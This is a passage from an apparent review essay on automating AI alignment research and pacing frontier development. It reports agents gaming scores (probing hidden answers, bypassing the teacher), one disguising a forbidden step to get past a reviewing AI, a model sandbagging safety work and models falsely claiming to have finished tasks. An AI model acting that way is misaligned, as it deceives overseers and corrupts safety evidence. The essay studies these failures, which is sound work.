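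Carlsmith doubts that such a pause is achievable and thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour without seriously trying to use it. He also questions whether enhanced humans would be safe. He argues that people are fairly comfortable with one another's motives largely because society limits what any one person can do, and that a vastly enhanced person might escape those limits. This is a good reply to anyone who treats enhancement as automatically safer, but it doesn't remove the ordering problem. Leahy and colleagues are wrong about the order if there is a sizeable sweet spot in which people can get useful work from AI they have only partly aligned, and right if there is none. Experiments with today's AI can show how useful it is, but they can't settle how much more capable it must become before it could take over.

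### Forethought's case for building tools early

AI labour could also help with problems other than alignment. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, identify three clusters of applications that could reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future:

- Epistemic tools help people see what is coming and decide what to do. Examples include forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers.
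- Coordination tools help people act together. AI might find a deal that rival companies both prefer to racing, or inspect a site for treaty violations without leaking its other secrets.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with particular dangers, through automated safety research, stronger information security or early detection of new pandemics.

Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to bring an important one forward by decades. The possible gain may be only weeks or a few months for tools with obvious commercial value, but it could be many months or even years for tools that investors neglect.

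A few months could still matter if they allow a remedy to arrive before the danger it addresses. Suppose, for illustration, that AI will be able to design a new kind of pathogen in month 20, and a system to detect it will be ready in month 22. Speeding up the detector by three months would make it ready in month 19, a month before the danger. But if the same work also sped up AI in general and brought the danger forward by two months, to month 18, the detector would still be a month late. For the remedy to come first, the work must speed it up by more than its original lag plus any time by which the work brings the danger forward. It must also come early enough for people to put it into use.

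Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four levers for speeding up a chosen AI tool. People can improve its training data and the tests that measure its performance. For automated research, this could mean collecting researchers' working notes and conversations, which show how they reach their results. People can also build scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out a task, even if the next model makes it obsolete. They can persuade companies and governments to give the tool more computing power, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. They can also remove barriers to adoption, for example by building a better interface or earning the trust of the institutions that will use the tool. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt leave out learning algorithms because improving them usually helps every application, including dangerous ones.

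Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would rather speed up protective tools than slow down dangerous ones. One group can usually build a useful tool without anyone's permission, and few people will object. Delaying a technology often requires agreement, because if one company holds back, another can take its place. Some protective work still depends on other people, though. A small team can collect data or write a test on its own, but only those who control large amounts of computing power can redirect it, and a treaty inspector is useless until governments let it in.

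They estimated in March 2025 that "perhaps around 30%" of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, and that more than half might do so once the tools became important. They argue that the area is neglected, that capabilities are advancing quickly and that entering a field early has advantages. They give no calculation for the 30%, so it is best read as a judgement that far too few people in the field were working on these tools.

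They concede several risks. Coordination tools could help a small group seize power, and tools for making binding commitments could lead people to extort one another with credible threats or lock in choices they later regret. Market investment might swamp an early effort, or a change in AI technology might make it irrelevant. Work on one tool might also speed up AI in general. They think this is unlikely to matter much for a negotiation tool, but quite possible for automated research, where methods developed in one field could help automate another. In such cases, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the benefit of the extra time people would have without it. Automated alignment research has perhaps the largest potential benefit of any tool on their list, but also one of the largest capabilities externalities.

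### The 2026 calls to pace development

Restraint was mostly a theoretical option when these proposals appeared. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that by June 2026 Anthropic wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. In September, Dario Amodei called for an immediate slowdown.

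In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes an argument similar to Carlsmith's about the sweet spot. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In this passage he values current models mainly as objects of study, whereas Carlsmith values them mainly as workers, but both conclude that extra time is more useful now than it would have been earlier.

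*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

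The waiting period is an unusually direct application of differential technological development, because it temporarily keeps the company from using the new model's labour for capabilities research while still allowing its use for safety research. Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment, promising to wait 14 days. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and moved staff to security and monitoring. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times interpreted the shorter period as a sign of commercial pressure.

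Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, called the 14 days wholly inadequate. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) assumes that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

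Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström says himself, because it assumes that capabilities research stops during each wait, when people and older models can continue it. Suppose research would go 1.5 times as fast with a new model as with the old one. In 14 days with the old model, the company would do a little over nine days' worth of research at the new model's speed, so the wait would delay it by less than five days. On the same assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay research by 20 to 30 days per generation, or four to six months over six generations. That is still well short of the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The safety work that the new model does during the wait may therefore reduce the risk more than the delay does.

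Competition helps explain why Anthropic does not wait longer on its own. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead for alignment research. This is close to the strategy Carlsmith outlined for the sweet spot. CA23 objects that the lead will probably be less than a month. If that is right, Anthropic could wait briefly without losing its lead, but might lose it during a wait of 60 to 90 days unless its rivals also had to wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the company's attempt to stay ahead also makes others race harder. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that its safety standards are too low to justify this.

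In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the September plan on different grounds. He questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei, who proposed the pace, runs the company that is winning the race. For now, Anthropic decides how long it waits. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would meet part of Karpf's objection, because it would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period substantially.

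## Automating alignment research: OpenAI's plan and the experiments of 2026

In automated alignment research, AI systems propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. In 2023, when no model could do this work, OpenAI made it the centre of its plan for controlling superintelligence. By 2026 Anthropic's models could do some of it, and two studies compared their results with those of human researchers.

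### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They wrote that RLHF depends on people being able to supervise AI, so it would not work for systems much smarter than people. They aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align more capable systems step by step.

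The plan had three steps. First, the team would develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. Second, they would validate the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. Third, they would stress-test the process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that their methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

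The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be spent over that period. The amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company acquired more. If OpenAI used ten times as much over the four years as it had secured by July 2023, the team would receive 2% of the total.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a *Fortune* article, Kahn (2024) reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or most of the total in the fourth year. Such a vague pledge gave the team little to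 hold OpenAI to. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team.

OpenAI still wants to automate alignment research, now as part of automating AI research in general. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research assignments, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but that figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI gave no separate figures for alignment research.

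OpenAI also warned that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Its current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (covered in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Slowing work on a dangerous model does not automatically shift resources to safety. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, computing power for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models. A company that wants alignment research to benefit from such restrictions has to assign the freed computing power to that research.

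### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Before it disbanded, the Superalignment team studied how a weaker AI model might supervise a stronger one. In this approach, called weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong "student" model on answers from a weak "teacher" model. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for AI systems more capable than people. Leike later joined Anthropic and helped run an experiment that gave the same problem to AI agents.

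The measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.23. To reach a PGR of 0.97, it would have to score 79.4%.

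In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They devised methods, trained models, shared their findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Their best method reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined agent time, which cost about $18,000.

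The agents worked about seven times as many hours as the two researchers, assuming the researchers worked eight-hour days (112 hours in total). But an agent-hour cost only $22, so a laboratory could afford many more of them. People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

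The agents' methods did not always work as well on other tasks and models. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how the 0.97 method would perform on a commercial model.

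The agents also gamed the scoring. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, but they disqualified the entries they caught. The first two tricks bypass the teacher, so they can earn a high PGR without teaching people anything about supervising AI whose work they can't check.

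Success might also advance capabilities as a side effect. A method that gets strong performance out of a model with poor training labels would be useful wherever good labels are scarce, including in capabilities research. The study did not measure this effect, which resembles the one disputed in the debate over RLHF.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train models out of bad behaviour. Their August study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and testing them on a small open model. Each test allowed about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents could not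 copy answers from a stronger model.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve performance on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following, and they hid one further safety benchmark from the agents. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

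The capability check excludes methods that make a model safer by making it worse at everything. A method that made the model more capable would still pass, so the check does not rule out a capabilities externality.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found something better on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could test and revise their methods many times, while the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which exaggerates their advantage because the top score is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 new runs that started from a human idea did no better than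 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the AI system that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and the agents were not trying hard to hide it.

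One trial came closer to what the Superalignment team had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. This is encouraging evidence that an AI system can help align a stronger successor, but the audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training.

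### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain why success on such problems might not carry over to the rest of alignment research. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them and on which experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but the researchers are concerned with those that people systematically misjudge.

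The most important of these is deciding whether the next AI system is safe enough to use. Researchers can't give a potentially dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies about the new system.

Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is one in five. Copies of one AI model share their training and many of their biases, so research by thousands of them may provide much less independent evidence than it appears to.

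Automated alignment research can produce wrong results even without sabotage. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in other sciences, but in alignment a company might act on a false assurance and release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

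Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models make errors of this general kind. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People could catch these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The argument that AI errors will become harder to catch than human ones is plausible, but it is a prediction, and human researchers also make undetected errors on fuzzy tasks.

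PGR illustrates the difficulty because researchers need correct answers to calculate it, both to score the student and to find the ceiling. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will let people train agents on fuzzy tasks as well. But researchers can't calculate PGR on a task that nobody can grade reliably, so they couldn't use it to check whether the training worked.

Sabotage is a separate problem. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a forum post by frmsaul (2026), notes that OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. If the model did capabilities research at full strength, this would be the differential sabotage that Carlsmith feared.

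### Which parts of alignment research the experiments cover

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In what he calls normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments can test those judgements. Conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, can't be tested this way before people have to rely on it, so they can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it.

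Both Anthropic studies are mainly number-go-up work. The agents designed experiments and interpreted results, as scientists do, but people chose the problems and the scores to improve. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating empirical alignment research because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He expects this automation to help with conceptual research too, since AI systems could run many experiments on methods for overseeing other AI systems.

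A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay thought this understated how much normal science depends on concepts. He had found two estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals, one about ten times the other. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, because one of the experiments had measured something else. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, experiments can test it. The commenter answered that people can usually check a missing idea that an AI system points out, but they can't check its assurance that nothing is missing. The August study has the same problem, because an agent can raise every honesty score without discovering a form of deception that the benchmarks overlook.

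Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field slightly differently, into empirical research (running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work (making a particular AI system more aligned). The April study and most of the August study automated empirical research, while Sonnet 5's training of Opus 4.8 was a small example of direct work. Neither study automated conceptual research, which he says includes designing benchmarks.

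He sees little reason to hurry the automation of empirical alignment research. It requires nearly the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so he expects it to happen anyway. If he is right, working to bring it forward would make little difference and may also speed up capabilities. He thinks speeding up the automation of conceptual research is probably worthwhile, though he calls this "somewhat fraught" because it could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

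### Whether automation favours alignment

AI is also getting better at capabilities research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, with a separate coding agent running the experiments. It measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those experts, and the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months.

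These tasks have clear scores and quick feedback, as capabilities research often does. But the results do not show that AI helps capabilities research more than alignment research. At least one of the eight tasks involved making models resist adversarial prompts, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not report separate speed-ups for the two kinds of research.

Models do less well at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced safety researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Together with the *TasteVal* results, this suggests that AI is weaker where feedback is poor, but the two tests used different models and kinds of task. *TASTE*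 also measures agreement with people, so a model would lose marks for recognizing a good idea that the researchers had missed.

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI takeoff?*, Jan Wehner predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. His main reasons are that capabilities research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering. He spent about a week on the forecast and describes his model as highly uncertain.

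The more fuzzy work a field involves, the less AI can speed it up. In an invented example, if 70% of alignment work and 90% of capabilities work were crisp, and AI made crisp tasks ten times faster but left fuzzy tasks unchanged, 100 days of alignment work would shrink to 37 days and 100 days of capabilities work to 19. Alignment research would become 2.7 times faster and capabilities research 5.3 times faster. But these figures leave out the computing power that experiments need. If half of the capabilities work consisted of waiting for training runs that AI could not shorten, it would take at least 50 days, and alignment would gain more. The August study's half-hour experiments suggest that some alignment research needs little computing power. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make experiments slower and could leave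 alignment improving more slowly than capabilities.

Better tools for safety research could narrow the difference. frmsaul points out that several benchmarks measure how well AI can automate capabilities research, but no large, general one exists for safety research. He or she proposes building one that companies would compete to top. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that a benchmark for judging safety research is almost the same as one for research judgement in general, so Anthropic could use it to improve its models at any kind of research. A defender replied that skill at one kind of hard-to-check research may not carry over well to others.

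No published study has measured how much the same AI system speeds up alignment research and capabilities research. One way to measure this would be to give researchers comparable projects of both kinds, allow AI help on a random half and compare progress. This would be fairly straightforward for crisp tasks, but fuzzy ones would first require a reliable way to tell good alignment work from work that merely looks good.
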